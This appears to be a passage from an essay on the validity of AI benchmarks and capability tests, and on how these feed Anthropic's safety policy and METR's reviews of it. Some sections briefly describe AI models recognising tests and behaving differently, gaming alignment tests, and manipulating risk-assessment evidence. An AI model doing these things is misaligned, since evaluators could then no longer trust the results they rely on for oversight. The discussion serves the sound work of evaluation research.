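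About 78 percent of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but 48 percent of those definitions were contested, so only about 41 percent of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. About 47 percent of the papers gave no evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers accepted fairly weak evidence, such as authors suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

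Many authors also chose questions because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that people can handle on paper, so a good score doesn't show that a model can solve the same problems with larger numbers.

These percentages reflect what authors reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its authors never tried to show that it is. The coding was also partly subjective. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

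In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined benchmark scores with a method adapted from Campbell and Fiske. They ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. If the labels are right, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models similarly, and a reasoning benchmark should agree less with a knowledge benchmark.

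Capability benchmarks for different concepts often agreed as strongly as those for the same concept. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept. The clearest failure was BBQ-accuracy, a test of social bias that ranked the models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. Companies often report it as their only bias benchmark when they release a model.

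The choice of models may explain part of the capabilities result. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and a range that wide would make almost any two rankings similar. Reasoning and knowledge might separate better among models of about the same size. Weak agreement among safety tests can also mean that they cover different parts of a broad concept. Even so, a company that reports a high score on a reasoning benchmark has mostly shown that its model is strong in general, which its training compute would already have suggested. The score is more informative when it is much higher or lower than the compute would predict.

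Another weakness is that most benchmarks give credit for a single success. A model with an independent 97 percent chance of answering a question correctly on each try will get five out of five right only about 86 percent of the time, so a model that looks almost perfect on one try can be much less impressive when it has to succeed every time.

The right measure of success depends on the threshold. Someone trying to make a weapon can ask the same question many times, so a model that succeeds only occasionally may be dangerous if the person can recognise a good answer. A model that replaces a research team has to be reliable over thousands of steps. Single-try accuracy could therefore understate a model's ability to help make a weapon and overstate its ability to replace a research team.

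Both studies of benchmarks mostly concern short-answer questions, but companies increasingly test agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using tools. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. In one of them, an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline-booking tasks. Of the 55 papers on testing agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no measure of agreement between graders that corrected for chance.

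Caban proposes multiplying the shares of validity preserved at each stage. If the tasks preserve 70 percent, the simulated users 80 percent and the grading 75 percent, then 42 percent remains. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb, and it is hard to say what 42 percent of validity would mean. The underlying point is still sound, because careful grading can't make up for the wrong tasks.

Public benchmarks also miss the dangers that matter most in safety policies. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Companies must therefore write their own tests for these abilities, and outsiders can seldom examine those tests.

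### How an outside evaluator judged the evidence

METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) assessed the argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. The evidence included a survey of Anthropic staff who used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on this evidence alone, but agreed because of what people had learned since the model's release, including from METR's own tests.

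In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different claim, that models acting on goals their developers never intended posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic had previously called this risk "very low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents, so events outside the tests had changed the assessment.

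The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This is a serious objection on Borsboom's account of validity, because a test measures the risk only if a higher risk would change its result.

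Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It lists as limitations that these abilities might be stronger than the company believes, that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

Anthropic and METR openly disagreed about the threshold for automated research. In the August report, Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached it. A news item on the trading platform Webull says the company was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for further gains to show. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found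 it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR had also investigated how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's main estimate as a doubling of the earlier rate of progress, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the investigation and was giving a personal opinion. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

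An interval from 1.3 to 3 can't show whether progress has doubled. The published part of the estimate also depends on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Comparing the points models gained in two periods is meaningful only if every point represents the same amount of improvement. If a point at the top represents less improvement than one lower down, steady progress will look like acceleration. The best evidence on these questions may be confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers.

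Cotra compares the estimate with what researchers report. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and computing for experiments contribute equally to finding better algorithms, labour has to increase by the square of that, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because later ideas take more work to find. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. The agreement is encouraging, but Cotra stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower, and METR's earlier research found that respondents to such surveys tend to be poorly calibrated.

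### Compute and capability tests compared

| | Training compute | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Developers can estimate it before training | Evaluators need a model to test, and must test again after major changes |
| Cost | A calculation from existing records | Expert time, and harder tasks as models improve |
| Coverage | Any danger that grows with compute, without showing which | Only dangers that somebody has thought to test |
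| Gaming | A developer can miscount, or distil a stronger model | A developer can test carelessly or train on similar tasks, and a model can behave differently when it recognises a test |
| Closeness to the ability | A predictor | An attempt to measure it |

The great advantage of these tests is that they closely match the ability being measured, but successes are stronger evidence than failures. A model that completes a task under fair conditions clearly has the ability to do it, while a failure may reflect a lack of ability, a badly designed task or too little effort to draw out the model's best performance. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Safety policies mostly rely on failures, since a company that wants to release a model has to show that the model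 can't do certain things.

The opposite problem arises when a model succeeds on every task, because the test then can't set an upper limit on its ability. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish a limit to the model's abilities. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on other signs, such as its poor choices about what to prioritise in an open-ended research task. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because the set of tasks was nearly saturated. In November, Kinniment and colleagues described the abilities relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure. A FLOP count doesn't saturate, though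 it becomes less informative as developers find other ways to improve models.

Compute also has the advantage that a model can't change the amount of arithmetic that went into its training, though it can influence its test results. This advantage will probably become more important. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that when models do well on tests of alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend), it is hard to tell whether training has just taught them to game the tests. Anthropic likewise warns in its policy that once models do much of the research behind a risk assessment, evaluators must consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence.

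### Using compute to decide when to test

A policy could use compute to decide when to test a model and the test results to decide what to do about it. Anthropic's policy worked roughly like this until 2026. This is reasonable because a mistaken trigger only leads to an unnecessary test, whereas choosing the wrong safeguards could do far more harm. The arrangement fails if a dangerous ability appears before compute reaches the level that triggers a test.

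Raw training compute is a poor trigger for testing on its own, because it misses many of the gains from better methods. Effective compute includes some of those gains, but the developer has to estimate it. A fixed schedule needs no estimate, but it becomes less strict as progress speeds up. By the figures in Anthropic's footnote, effective compute normally triples in six months. If progress doubles in speed, it grows ninefold in the same time. The old fourfold trigger would have required tests about every seven and a half months at the normal rate and every four months at the faster one. Anthropic's current six-month schedule is therefore at least as strict as the old trigger at the normal rate, but six months would be too long a gap during the acceleration that the company is watching for.

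The extra analysis for significantly more capable models should fill that gap if the company recognises such models promptly. A safer rule would require new tests after a fixed period or a set increase in training compute, whichever came first. It would also add an inexpensive benchmark index to catch models that improve for other reasons. The compute trigger could be approximate, since it would only have to prevent a much larger model from going untested.

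A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under its existing safeguards only if the model was far enough from the policy's thresholds, so an inconclusive test result counted in favour of caution. By February 2026 the company found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for AI research, and said that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. It had already promised, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. Acting as if a model had crossed the threshold is a sensible response to a weak test when the precaution is a report, but it would be much more burdensome if the precaution were to stop training.

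The current policy relies less on fixed consequences. Anthropic now writes an argument about the overall risk, and its chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the argument is adequate. The policy guarantees a full outside review only if the company concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and has also heavily redacted the report. A trust that oversees the company can request a review at other times. If the company's tests wrongly place a model below the threshold, the policy therefore does not guarantee the review that might have found the mistake.
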